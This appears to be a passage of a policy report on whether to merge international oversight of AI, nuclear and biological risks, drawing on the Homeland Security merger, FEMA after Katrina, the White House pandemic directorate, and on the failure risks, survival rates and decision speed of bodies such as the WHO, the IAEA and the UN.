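Rules about how to spend the money also mattered. Terry Ebbert, the head of homeland security for New Orleans, asked for cheap aluminium boats so that police and firefighters could rescue people from floods, but the department refused. Alabama held about 50 training exercises a year, and its officials told the House committee that federal rules required a terrorist scenario in almost all of them. When GAO asked local emergency services whether the department's training, exercises and grants covered all hazards, 31 of the 39 that answered said no. GAO did not choose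 the services at random, so their answers cannot be generalised to the whole country, but they predate the hurricane.

Suzanne Mencer, who had run the grants office, replied that cities could buy anything useful in a natural disaster if it was also useful against terrorists. They had spent $925 million on radios in fiscal year 2004. GAO's analysis partly supports her. The department had listed 36 capabilities that emergency services needed, such as search and rescue, and GAO judged that 30 of them applied to both terrorist attacks and other disasters. The other six concerned preventing attacks and protecting likely targets. Spending on one hazard therefore helped considerably with the other, but AI, nuclear and biological oversight overlap much less.

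### A merger that was supposed to cost nothing

President George W. Bush first opposed creating the Department of Homeland Security, then proposed a larger version than anyone else had. The White House considered including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast argue that Bush changed his mind partly to avoid losing a fight in Congress, and partly because a vast merger served domestic aims that had little to do with security. He promised the new department would need no extra money. The agencies therefore received new security duties without new budgets and had to take resources from their older work, which the paper calls "legacy mandates". Cohen and colleagues show that legislators and staff understood at the time that this older work could suffer.

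The study acknowledges that it is unclear whether Bush's advisers meant to weaken the older duties, but the budget mechanism does not depend on their intentions. Governments that promoted an international merger as a way to save money would create the same pressure.

Resources in the new department seem to have shifted toward homeland security and away from other work after the merger. *Running Aground* (Cuéllar 2007) reports that the Coast Guard, the department's largest agency, cut its yearly spending on environmental protection from over $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005. Across the department, the share of resources for work other than homeland security fell from 40 per cent in 2003 to 10 per cent in 2006, while the total budget stayed nearly flat. Those shares depend on which activities the department labels as homeland security, but the Coast Guard figures do not.

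The timing weakens the case against the merger, however. When the Coast Guard joined the department in 2003, it was already reporting 64 per cent fewer hours on environmental protection than before the attacks, and 43 per cent fewer on enforcing safety at sea. The merger did not start this change in priorities, which happened mostly while the Coast Guard still belonged to the Department of Transportation, though it may have made the change permanent, as Cuéllar argues.

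### Other explanations for the failure at Katrina

FEMA might have shrunk under the Bush administration even if it had stayed independent. In 2001, two years before the merger, its new director, Joe Allbaugh, told Congress that federal disaster aid might have grown into an oversized entitlement and that states should take the leading role again.

The Army Corps of Engineers, which builds flood defences, is a rough comparison because it stayed outside the department. The Los Angeles Times' *A Diminished FEMA Scrambles to the Rescue* reported that week that the Corps' requests for money to protect the Louisiana coast had also been cut deeply over the previous three years. Work to strengthen the New Orleans levees had almost stopped in 2004. The Corps lost this money without being merged, when the White House gave priority to defence and security, which is strong evidence against blaming FEMA's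 whole decline on the merger.

FEMA had also failed while it was independent. Richard Skinner, the department's inspector general, reminded Congress that FEMA was severely criticized after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. In *Statement of Richard L. Skinner* (2009), he cited the political scientist Donald Kettl, who credited FEMA's good years in the 1990s more to its director, James Lee Witt, than to its independence. Kettl concluded, "Structure matters. But leadership counts far more." Brown, by contrast, was a lawyer with little disaster experience before he joined FEMA.

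Katrina would have strained any agency. It required three major disaster declarations and separate field operations in three states. The House committee thought that in some respects FEMA did more than it had ever done. The Heritage Foundation pointed out in *Cabinet-Level FEMA Not Needed* that other federal agencies and state and local governments also failed.

Some of the damage from the reorganisation had little to do with joining hazards. In 2003 the first secretary, Tom Ridge, moved most preparedness grants out of FEMA over Brown's objections. The staff who helped states plan for a disaster then worked in a different office from those who would respond to it. The department also assigned the national response plan to the Transportation Security Administration, which hired a contractor to write it, although FEMA would have to carry it out. These decisions separated tasks that belonged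 together, and an international merger could do the same if, for example, it put all laboratory visits in one division and all outbreak response in another.

The evidence supports a limited form of the crowding claim. The 2001 attacks would have moved money and attention towards terrorism even without the merger, but the merger added overhead costs and gave a secretary whose main concern was terrorism the power to reassign FEMA's work. People who managed disasters saw the danger at the time. In April 2005, four months before Katrina, the president of their national association, Dave Liebersbach, told Congress that the government would fail if the previous year's hurricanes came again in five years.

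### What Congress restored in 2006

Congress kept FEMA in the department but gave it more independence. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of October 2006 returned many preparedness functions to FEMA. It required the department to maintain FEMA as a distinct entity and took away the secretary's power to reorganise it or transfer its functions and assets at will. FEMA's head would report directly to the secretary and act as the president's principal adviser on emergencies. FEMA later took charge of almost all the department's grants, covering both terrorism and natural disasters.

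This moved FEMA from something like a division of a full merger towards a legally protected division of an umbrella body. Skinner, who was supposed to be independent of the department's leaders but was one of its officials, thought the arrangement was working by 2009. The Coast Guard and FEMA held 13 joint exercises between 1999 and 2002 and 59 between 2003 and 2006, though joint exercises measure activity more than results. During the 2008 hurricanes, the Transportation Security Administration sent 366 employees to help FEMA hand out supplies.

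The merger may have had another benefit. *The Political Economy of FEMA* found that, after the merger, disaster spending was no longer higher in states whose representatives sat on the committees that oversaw FEMA. The study period ended before Katrina, so this improvement came from the merger or something else that happened at the same time, not from the 2006 law.

Skinner admitted that Congress could give FEMA's head access to the president but could not make the president listen. He also warned against taking FEMA out of the Department of Homeland Security, because the agencies' finances, computer systems and purchasing had become entangled since 2003. A merger can therefore become harder to reverse each year, even if it works badly.

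### The White House directorate for global health security

The White House merger left offices little money to compete for, because the National Security Council (NSC) staff brief the president and coordinate the departments but don't run large programmes. After the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the Obama administration added a directorate for global health security and biodefense to this staff. In 2018 the Trump administration merged it with the directorates for arms control and for terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction.

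Beth Cameron, who had run the health directorate, attacked the decision on 13 March 2020, two days after the WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic. Her article, *I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it* (The Washington Post, 2020), made the reorganisation a national controversy. The Daily Signal's *The Truth About the Charge That Trump 'Eliminated' White House Pandemic Office* quotes a passage in which she accepted that biological experts were still working in the White House. Her complaint was about leadership. She told the news channel Cheddar, in *Former White House Pandemic Official Calls for Unified Response to Reopening*, that the country would have been better prepared with a practised senior team "whose only job it was to look at pandemic threats".

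Three days after her article, Tim Morrison, who had led the combined directorate for a year from 2018, replied in *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office* (2020). He argued that the three subjects plainly overlapped and that the combined team was stronger because experts could work together. The NSC staff had also grown fourfold since the Clinton years, to nearly 400, and officials of both parties thought it was too large. He listed the team's work, including the National Biodefense Strategy of 2018, an order to modernise flu vaccines and the American response to Ebola in Congo. He said later staff cuts had spared the biodefence experts, but he gave no numbers.

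Morrison and Cameron were both defending their own records, and their accounts mostly fit together. Morrison's list shows that biological work continued. Cameron argues that the person in charge of it now had other things to do, and in 2018 the administration was indeed negotiating with North Korea over its nuclear weapons and preparing to leave a missile treaty with Russia. Only a record of what reached the president, and how quickly, could show whether biology had become a lower priority.

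Cameron's view had support before anyone outside China knew of the virus. In November 2019, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, urged the government to restore the directorate and put a senior official in charge. The health department had spent much of that year simulating a flu pandemic in which 586,000 Americans died. Its draft findings in October were that the government was short of money, preparation and coordination, according to a summary in KFF Health News' *Government Pandemic Simulations Over Past Year Highlighted U.S. Vulnerabilities*. Little changed before the real pandemic. A separate directorate might have pressed these findings on the president.

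A separate directorate might also have failed. The administration heard a briefing on its predecessor's pandemic playbook in 2017, before the merger, and reportedly did not adopt it. Just Security's *Timeline of the Coronavirus Pandemic and U.S. Response* quotes an official who called the playbook dated and said that newer plans had replaced it. If he was wrong, the neglect of pandemic planning began while the directorate was still separate.

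President Biden restored the separate directorate in January 2021 and brought Cameron back to run it. More Americans died of COVID-19 in 2021 than in 2020, but vaccines, new variants and the actions of the fifty states all affected those totals, so they are a poor measure of how much either arrangement helped.

### Nuclear and biological detection in one office

The closest American precedent for joining nuclear and biological oversight dates from December 2017, when the Department of Homeland Security combined its Domestic Nuclear Detection Office with most of its Office of Health Affairs to form the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. Congress authorized the new office in law a year later. The nuclear office had been spending about $350 million a year and the health office a little over $120 million. The new office received roughly $430 million a year at first, less than the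 two had spent together, but some of the health work had moved elsewhere, so the difference may not reflect a cut.

GAO had examined the plan in 2016 and found that the department had not properly documented how the benefits compared with the costs and problems a merger might cause. In staff surveys, morale in the new office ranked at or near the bottom of several hundred federal units. Low morale after a reorganisation is a drawback of merging, but it is weak evidence of crowding, because it can affect the favoured hazard's staff as much as anyone.

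The best test of the merger is BioWatch, a programme that has sampled the air in more than 30 metropolitan areas since 2003 for signs of a biological attack. Staff take filters to a laboratory, and results can take up to 36 hours. The merged office planned a faster system, but GAO reported in 2021 that the work was still at an early stage and faced serious technical problems, including the risk of false alarms. A critic could take this as evidence that an office with nuclear roots was neglecting biology.

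The history of BioWatch counts against that reading. The department cancelled an earlier attempt at a faster system in 2014, when the health office was still responsible for biological detection. An automatic sensor must distinguish a dangerous bacterium from harmless relatives that live in soil, which was difficult both before and after the merger. There is little reason to think the merger caused this problem, although it did not solve it.

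The department later reversed part of the merger. In 2022 it moved its chief medical officer and much of the remaining health work into a new Office of Health Security. The 2018 law had authorised the combined office for only five years, and Congress then renewed it through short extensions. In 2025 the second Trump administration's budget proposal for fiscal year 2026 called for dissolving the combined office and dividing its work among other parts of the department.

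### How far these cases apply to an international body

All three cases come from one government, and none has a proper comparison group. The Army Corps and the early Coast Guard figures come closest to providing one, and both suggest that the crisis had a larger effect than the merger. The sample is also biased, because Congress investigates merged agencies after disasters, while mergers that work without trouble get little study.

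Crises are likely to make the effects of a merger hard to isolate for an international body too. Governments would be most willing to merge AI, nuclear and biological oversight after a frightening event, probably one involving AI. Spending on AI would then rise with or without a merger. But the new institution would write its first budget, choose its first director and hire its first staff while one hazard dominated attention, as Homeland Security did in 2003.

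An international agency would also be slower to reorganise. Ridge could take grants away from FEMA despite its director's protests, and two presidents could abolish and restore a White House directorate without asking Congress. The head of an international agency cannot reassign duties set by treaty, and member states vote on the budget. Work on one hazard would probably lose resources more slowly there, through a series of budget decisions. Repair would be slower too. Congress passed its protections for FEMA thirteen months after Katrina, while a large share of a treaty's members must usually ratify an amendment before it takes effect.

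An international merger would also bring different benefits. FEMA gained most when it could borrow people from the rest of the department, and an airport screener needs very little training to hand out water after a hurricane. A merged body could share drivers, interpreters and aircraft in an emergency, but its nuclear, biological and AI specialists could rarely stand in for one another.

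## When one failure disables oversight of all three hazards

Nuclear inspectors and epidemiologists cannot do each other's work, such as verifying a uranium stockpile or tracing an outbreak. This limits how much a merged body's staff could help one another in an emergency, and how much separate bodies can help when one of them fails. If a political crisis crippled the WHO, the IAEA would not take over its disease surveillance, but it would continue inspecting nuclear sites.

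### Separate bodies contain a failure but cannot cover for it

A single point of failure is a part whose loss stops every function that depends on it. In a full merger, the governing board, the head, the budget, the founding treaty, the agreement with the host country and the computer network would all be single points of failure. Baruch's idea of one authority with plants in many countries would have removed only the weakness of a shared location.

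Keeping the IAEA, the WHO and the AI bodies separate provides containment but not redundancy. Containment means that a failure in one part does not spread to the others, as when watertight compartments stop a leak from flooding a whole ship. Redundancy means that a second part can take over if the first fails, as a ship's second engine can. If one of the bodies fails, the others can keep working, but the world still loses the function that body performed.

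Regional bodies provide some redundancy. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, has its own inspectors who account for nuclear material alongside the IAEA's, and Argentina and Brazil run a joint agency that does the same in their countries. African and European disease centres watch for outbreaks, as the WHO does. Merging the global bodies would leave these organisations in place.

International investment law is an example of fuller redundancy. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, summarises Peinhardt and Wellhausen's finding that states that quit some investment treaties remain bound by most of the protections they had promised to foreign investors, because so many other treaties overlap. No comparable set of treaties would let inspectors into a country that had shut out the IAEA.

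Redundancy and containment protect less if one event can disable several supposedly independent bodies at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A flood that disables a power station's main pump and its backup is one example, and a government that stops paying several international organisations in the same year may be another.

### The chance of losing one function or all three

Suppose each of three separate bodies has a 10 per cent chance of becoming disabled within a decade, and their failures are independent. The chance that all three keep working is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent, so the chance that at least one fails is 27.1 per cent. The chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If a single merged body has the same risk of failure as each separate body, the chance of losing all three functions is 10 per cent.

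The average number of functions lost is 0.3 in both arrangements. A merger changes only how the losses fall, making them rarer and larger.

| Functions lost in a decade | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent bodies | 72.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Three bodies with a shared 5% risk | 80.8% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| One merged body | 90% | 0 | 0 | 10% |

Suppose any oversight body, separate or merged, has a 10% chance of failing, and separate bodies fail independently. Losing oversight of each hazard causes 1 unit of harm, and losing all three at once causes an extra x. The expected harm is then 0.3 + 0.001x with three separate bodies and 0.3 + 0.1x with a merged one. On these assumptions, merging does more harm than good if x is positive.

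There are good reasons to think x is positive. Governments have a limited number of diplomats and experts who can rebuild a broken institution, and rebuilding three at once would stretch them. A surviving body can also lend lawyers, premises or laboratories to the failed body's replacement. Some dangers also involve more than one hazard. If someone used an AI model to design a pathogen, having either AI evaluators or outbreak teams would be better than having neither.

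But x could be negative. If losing any one function could lead to a global catastrophe, losing the other two adds little, so the aim is to minimise the chance of at least one failure, which is 27.1 per cent with separate bodies and 10 per cent with a merged one. People who worry mainly about human extinction might therefore favour the merger on this point, provided the merged body is no more likely to fail than each separate one.

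The second row of the table allows for common causes. Each body still has a total risk of 10 per cent, but half of it now comes from a shared shock that has a 5 per cent chance of disabling all three. Each body also has a separate risk of about 5.3 per cent. The chance that all three fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, which is just over 5 per cent. The expected harm becomes 0.3 + 0.05x, so separation keeps about half its advantage over a merger. If the shared shock accounted for the whole 10 per cent, the advantage would disappear.

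The weakest assumption is that a merged body would have the same risk of being disabled as each of its predecessors. A dispute over nuclear inspections, a pandemic or AI rules could disable it. If anything that would have disabled one of the separate bodies also disabled the merged body, its risk would be 27.1 per cent, and it would lose an average of 0.81 of its three functions.

Most causes would probably spread only some of the time. Let c be the chance that a failure which starts in one division disables another. Each function then survives if its own division has no failure and neither of the other two divisions passes one on, so the expected number of functions lost is:

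3 × [1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.1c)²]

This gives 0.30 when c is 0, 0.56 when c is 0.5 and 0.81 when c is 1. Firewalls between divisions are meant to lower c. A merger could also reduce the original 10 per cent risks, for example by giving a tiny unit the protection of a large staff. Whether a merger makes oversight more or less fragile is an empirical question that depends on which effect is larger.

### When overlap between agencies helps

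Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) is the classic defence of overlap between agencies, which reformers who want to merge them usually regard as waste. Landau, a political scientist, began with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed by using other features of the aircraft, because an airliner has spare ways of doing most things. Landau thought public agencies should have them too. In a passage quoted by Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argues that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts cannot detect its own errors.

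Landau's argument depends on agencies failing independently. Two agencies that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred only if one's failure does not make the other's more likely. Jonathan Bendor tested the idea on American public transport in *Parallel Systems* (1985) and found that rivalry could lead agencies to expose weaknesses in each other's plans. But transport planners could do each other's work, which the IAEA and the WHO mostly can't, so these arguments support having two bodies watch the same danger more than keeping nuclear and health work apart.

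AI and biological oversight could overlap mainly in watching for the use of AI to make biological weapons. Two teams might examine the same model, and the value of the second team would depend on how governments combined their judgements. Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993) analyses this problem at NASA, which could err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by delaying a safe one. Requiring every unit to approve a launch makes unsafe launches rarer but needless delays more common, while letting any one unit approve it has the opposite effect.

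The same trade-off applies to warnings about an AI model. Suppose two independent teams each miss a real danger 20 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm about a harmless model 10 per cent of the time.

| Rule for sounding the alarm | Misses a real danger | Raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One team decides alone | 20% | 10% |
| Either team can sound it | 4% | 19% |
| Both teams must agree | 36% | 1% |

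Adding a second team makes oversight safer only under the second rule. Under the third, it nearly doubles the chance of missing a danger. A full merger would tend to produce either one team or two teams whose shared director must approve any warning, and that director could become a single point of failure. Separate bodies can each publish their findings, which comes closer to the second rule, but governments would have to handle more false alarms.

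More overseers can also create new risks. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, examined the rush to add guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001 and gave three reasons why extra guards might reduce security. An added guard may secretly work for the attackers. Guards may make less effort when they assume others are watching, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected.

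Adding guards can quickly raise the risk that at least one is disloyal. If one guard in a thousand is disloyal, that risk is 9.5 per cent in a force of 100 and 18.1 per cent in a force of 200. Likewise, if two international bodies both tested dangerous AI models, or both held sensitive data about viruses, a thief would have two possible targets. Separate AI and biological bodies might also each wait for the other to act if their responsibilities were vaguely divided, and one body with a clear duty could do better in that respect.

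Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security force. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including the shared weakness that disloyal insiders create. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, suggested further harmful effects, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. But he pointed out that these arguments show only that the size of a force needs careful thought, not that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit.

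Overseers also have aims of their own. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that can disagree with the politicians who create them and can choose how hard to work. In this model, redundancy helps most when every agency disagrees with the politicians. If one agency shares their aims, adding others can make things worse, because each may leave the work to the rest. An international body answers to nearly 200 governments with different aims, so a second overseer is likely to be useful to at least some of them.

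### Which international organisations die

Nobody keeps a count of disabled international organisations, but *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) counts those that no longer exist. Of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist by 2015. They had lasted 23 years on average. In 101 of these cases, another organisation absorbed the original, merged with it or formally replaced it, so its work may have continued. States dissolved most of the rest or let them fall into disuse. Roughly a fifth of the 561 organisations ended without a successor.

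The rate at which international organisations die varies with world politics. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *What kills international organisations?*, puts it at 6 per cent of existing organisations per decade in 1979–88, 18 per cent in 1989–98, as the Cold War ended, and 6 per cent again in 1999–2016. The 10 per cent used above is within that range. It is probably too high for the chance that the IAEA or the WHO will die, because both are old and have members in almost every part of the world, but it could be too low for the chance that either will be seriously disabled for a time.

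Organisations with more members do survive better. Global bodies had a failure rate of 28 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for regional ones, and in the 2018 statistical model each extra member was associated with a risk of death about 3 per cent lower. A large membership makes an organisation less vulnerable to any one country leaving and gives more governments a stake in it. However, successful bodies also attract members, which may explain part of the correlation. A merger would gain little from this effect in any case, because most countries already belong to both the IAEA and the WHO.

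A merger would enlarge the staff, and there is evidence that this helps too. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas summarise a study of 150 organisations in which Debre and Dijkstra found that bodies with large secretariats were less likely to dissolve because they coped better with outside pressure. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815, a much lower rate than among minor ones. This protection would matter most for the four-person unit that serves the biological weapons treaty and for the new AI bodies.

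However, a full merger could make an old organisation as vulnerable as a new one. The risk of death is highest in an organisation's first three decades and levels off at about 50 years. Between 1939 and 1949, 55 per cent of organisations less than ten years old died, compared with less than a third of all organisations. Older organisations have had time to build expertise and habits of cooperation with governments. The WHO and the IAEA are both well past 50, and a new treaty could remove the protection their age gives them. If governments instead gave AI work to the IAEA under its existing Statute, it would keep that protection.

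A broad mandate does not clearly help an organisation survive. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni expected it to, because a body with several tasks can fall back on one when another loses support. The 2018 study reports higher survival among bodies with several broad functions, but the separate measure of scope in its statistical model is weakly associated with lower survival. In the periods she examined for the later study, neither broad scope nor centralisation significantly reduced organisational deaths. There is therefore little support for the claim that a merged body would be more likely to survive because it had three jobs.

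The type of work matters more, with security organisations more than twice as likely to cease to exist as technical ones. The International Bureau of Education, founded in 1925 to exchange research on schooling, shows why. In 1963 newly independent African states wanted Portugal excluded from the bureau's yearly conference because of its colonial policies. The directors refused, arguing that a technical body should stay out of politics and that other organisations could handle the matter. A merged body would find it harder to give that answer, because it would have to deal with both the vaccination campaign and the dispute over a weapons programme.

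An organisation can also survive while doing almost nothing. The political scientist Julia Gray calls such bodies zombies. A merged institution with many members, a large staff and a stake in its own future might be hard to abolish and still fail at all three tasks. That could be worse than being dissolved, because governments would have less reason to create a replacement.

### The American withdrawal from the WHO

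On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the WHO, accusing it of mishandling the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States had provided about 18 per cent of the WHO's funding, according to Daily Maverick's *WHO chief to cut costs, reset priorities after US exit, document shows* (2025). The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. By then the United States had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025 and owed about $260 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026).

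Other donors also cut their contributions. The WHO reduced its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and its headquarters departments from 76 to 34. It had 9,401 staff at the start of 2025 and lost 2,371, about a quarter, according to a summary of press reports (林, *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, 2026). China became the largest dues payer, but its voluntary contributions were still low in 2025 (The Star, *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?*, 2026).

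The WHO was weaker but kept working. Its head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in February 2026 that it had reached "a position of stability", and in September he denied that it was in crisis and ruled out another wave of cuts, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. He has an interest in reassuring donors, but his account fits the historical pattern. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and found that one member's departure did not generally raise the risk that an organisation would cease to exist, but that the risk rose when a larger share of members left. Departures by a region's leading power were associated with survival, and many of these powers later rejoined.

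Because the WHO and the IAEA are separate, the United States was able to leave the WHO over a dispute about a pandemic and stay in the IAEA, whose inspections it values. If they had been one institution, leaving would have deprived nuclear inspection of its largest contributor.

However, the United States might have stayed in a merged body, since a government that wants inspectors in Iran might put up with a health division it dislikes. The merger would then have protected the health budget. This is the best argument that merging reduces political risk. But suppose a departure does equal damage to each of a body's functions, and that the United States would otherwise leave only the WHO. Leaving a merged body would then do three times as much damage because it would affect all three functions, so the merger helps only if it cuts the chance of departure by more than two-thirds.

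A third possibility is that the United States remains a member but refuses to pay for health work, as it has done with parts of the UN's budget. A merged board could then offset some of the loss by moving money from the nuclear and AI divisions, which separate organisations cannot do for one another. But the ring-fenced budgets that protect biology's funding from the AI division would prevent such transfers. Governments would have to choose between letting divisions cover each other's shortfalls and protecting each division's budget from the others.

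### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

In June 2025 Israel fought a 12-day war with Iran, and the United States joined in strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then restricted the IAEA's access. TRT World's *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation* reported that inspectors later returned to some facilities the attacks had not damaged. But a second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes.

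In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Its inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September but had no access to other facilities. The agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

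By the IAEA's last estimate, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. Weapons normally use about 90 per cent. The agency does not know where that material is now, nor the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due at the plant the next day, when the attacks began. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that a failure to verify the material is not evidence that Iran has diverted it.

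This was a serious failure, but only in one country. The agency continued its work elsewhere, including at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in the Ukrainian war zone, and a merged body would almost certainly have kept its health and AI functions in the rest of the world too. The risk would have been greater inside Iran, because a government that suspects inspectors of helping its enemies choose targets may not trust outbreak investigators who work for the same director and send reports through the same computer system.

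Suspicion of this kind has spread from security work to health work before. In 2011, the public learned that the CIA had used a fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan to search for Osama bin Laden. Militants later banned polio vaccination in areas they controlled, and gunmen killed vaccinators, who had nothing to do with the operation.

Iraq offers a closer comparison. In December 1998 the IAEA's nuclear inspectors and UNSCOM, a UN commission that dealt with biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles, left the country shortly before American and British air strikes. Iraq did not let either resume its full work. In January 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, and by the end of that year the Security Council had replaced the commission. The IAEA returned in January 2000 to check declared nuclear material under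 a separate, ordinary inspection agreement with Iraq. Wider weapons inspections did not resume until November 2002.

The air strikes and Iraq's refusal stopped both groups, even though they belonged to separate organisations. Separation still had some value, because the scandal over UNSCOM did not end the IAEA's older agreement. But the checks in 2000 were narrow, and inspectors could not use them to look for a hidden weapons programme.

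Even before any inspector lost access, the director of a merged body might soften or delay a harsh nuclear report, knowing that it could get the health division expelled from the country. Merging could also protect inspectors' access, since a country that depended on the body's help during an epidemic would lose more by expelling them. Iran's conduct suggests that this protection would be weak during a war, because it has already accepted a referral to the Security Council rather than let inspectors in.

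### The UN's shortage of cash

The UN's finances are a better example of one cause affecting several bodies. In January 2026 Secretary-General Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" by July. Massoud (2026) reports in *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'* that members owed a record $1.56 billion to the regular budget at the end of 2025, and that the UN had collected only 76.7 per cent of that year's dues. The United States owed roughly 95 per cent of the debt, and its total arrears exceeded $4.6 billion when peacekeeping and other accounts were included.

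The UN cannot borrow from banks, so it saves cash by spending more slowly. Its rules made matters worse by requiring it to credit members for unspent money, even money it had never received. Zee News' *UN risks ‘imminent financial collapse’* reported that the UN had to return $227 million this way in January alone. In Geneva, where the biological weapons treaty's members meet, the UN switched off escalators and turned down the heating.

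The General Assembly adopted a regular budget for 2026 of $3.45 billion, about 7 per cent less than the year before, and the UN abolished some 2,900 posts. Jose Navarro, in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), argues that such cuts reduce spending but do not make members pay. At the end of June the Assembly suspended the rule on returning unspent money. Even so, the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said that cash would run out after August, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). He planned to stop other payments so that the September meeting of world leaders could go ahead. It did, so the UN avoided a shutdown at least until then.

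The crisis threatened some of the oversight bodies more than others. The AI panel, the Global Dialogue and the biological treaty's unit all depend on the UN Secretariat, although the treaty's members pay for the unit. The IAEA and the WHO collect their own dues and keep their own accounts, so they can still pay staff if the UN runs out of money.

The risk would therefore depend heavily on where governments put a merged body. Placing it inside the UN Secretariat would expose nuclear inspection and outbreak response to a cash shortage that they now largely escape. Making it an independent agency with its own dues could protect AI oversight from that shortage. Støre and Stubb were wary of tying a new AI institution too closely to the UN, though for political reasons.

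An organisation with its own income has even more protection. The European Commission for the Danube, which kept the lower river open to shipping from 1856, could collect tolls from ships and borrow on private markets. When war between Austria and Prussia brought it close to bankruptcy in 1866, it issued bonds secured by the tolls. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni credits these powers with helping it through that crisis and the Great Depression. They did not protect it from Nazi Germany, which declared it dissolved in 1940. A modern equivalent might be a fee on companies that train the largest AI models, but governments would have to agree to it, and the overseer would then depend on those companies for money.

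### The donors and members that the bodies already share

Supporters of a merger can reply that separate bodies already depend on the same governments. The United States is due to pay 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and about a quarter of the IAEA's, and it was the WHO's largest donor. China is due to pay 20 per cent of the UN's regular budget and now pays the most dues to the WHO. One change of government in Washington led the United States to withdraw from the WHO and refuse to pay the UN, and in January 2026 it also withdrew from 31 UN agencies. The same government took part in the strikes that preceded Iran's restrictions on inspectors.

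Research on withdrawals also supports this reply. States most often leave an organisation because their preferences have diverged from those of other members, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. Organisations that nearly every country has joined have nearly the same members, so a government at odds with the majority in one will probably be at odds with it in the others.

Yet sharing donors does not make organisations fail at the same time. The United States chose which organisations to leave, and it kept its seat on the IAEA's board. Most international organisations survived even a common shock as large as the Second World War. Of the 62 that existed in 1939, 45 still existed ten years later. Those that did not survive were disproportionately European and political, while technical bodies with members on several continents tended to last.

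The table's row with a shared 5 per cent risk is therefore more realistic than the row with three independent bodies, although nobody can say whether half the risk is shared. The reply is strongest on money, because the same few treasuries fund all the bodies and a merger would add little to that dependence. It is much weaker on disputes about a single subject, since Iran's dispute with the IAEA has not closed any WHO offices and the American dispute with the WHO has not removed any inspectors from nuclear plants.

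## How fast treaty bodies decide and how fast AI changes

An international body that survives every political crisis can still act too late. Governments usually need years to negotiate a treaty, while AI developers release stronger models every few months. A body that could act only by consensus might therefore always be regulating models that are several years old. How serious the delay is depends on the decision, because some decisions take decades and others take weeks.

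### Four kinds of delay

To found the body, governments first have to agree on its tasks and write a treaty. The treaty then usually enters into force only after enough countries have ratified it. Governments may later want to change the rules. The body also has to act on cases, such as an outbreak or a suspicious site.

| Delay | Example | Start and end | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding a body or writing a treaty | IAEA | First proposal, December 1953, to agreed Statute, October 1956 | 2 years 10 months |
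| | WHO Pandemic Agreement | Decision to negotiate, December 2021, to adoption, May 2025 | 3 years 5 months |
| Bringing the treaty into force | IAEA Statute | October 1956 to July 1957 | 9 months |
| | BWC | April 1972 to March 1975 | Almost 3 years |
| | WHO Pandemic Agreement | May 2025 onwards | 18 months so far, not yet open for signature |
| Changing the rules | IAEA Additional Protocol | 1993 to May 1997 | About 4 years, then country by country |
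| | Checks on compliance with the BWC | January 1995 to July 2001 | 6½ years, no agreement |
| Acting on a case | WHO and COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 to 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
| | IAEA and Iran's secret sites | August 2002 to February 2006 | 3½ years |

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, and the IAEA legally existed by July 1957. That was quick for a new institution with inspectors, especially during the Cold War. The Statute needed only 18 ratifications, but at least three had to come from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States.

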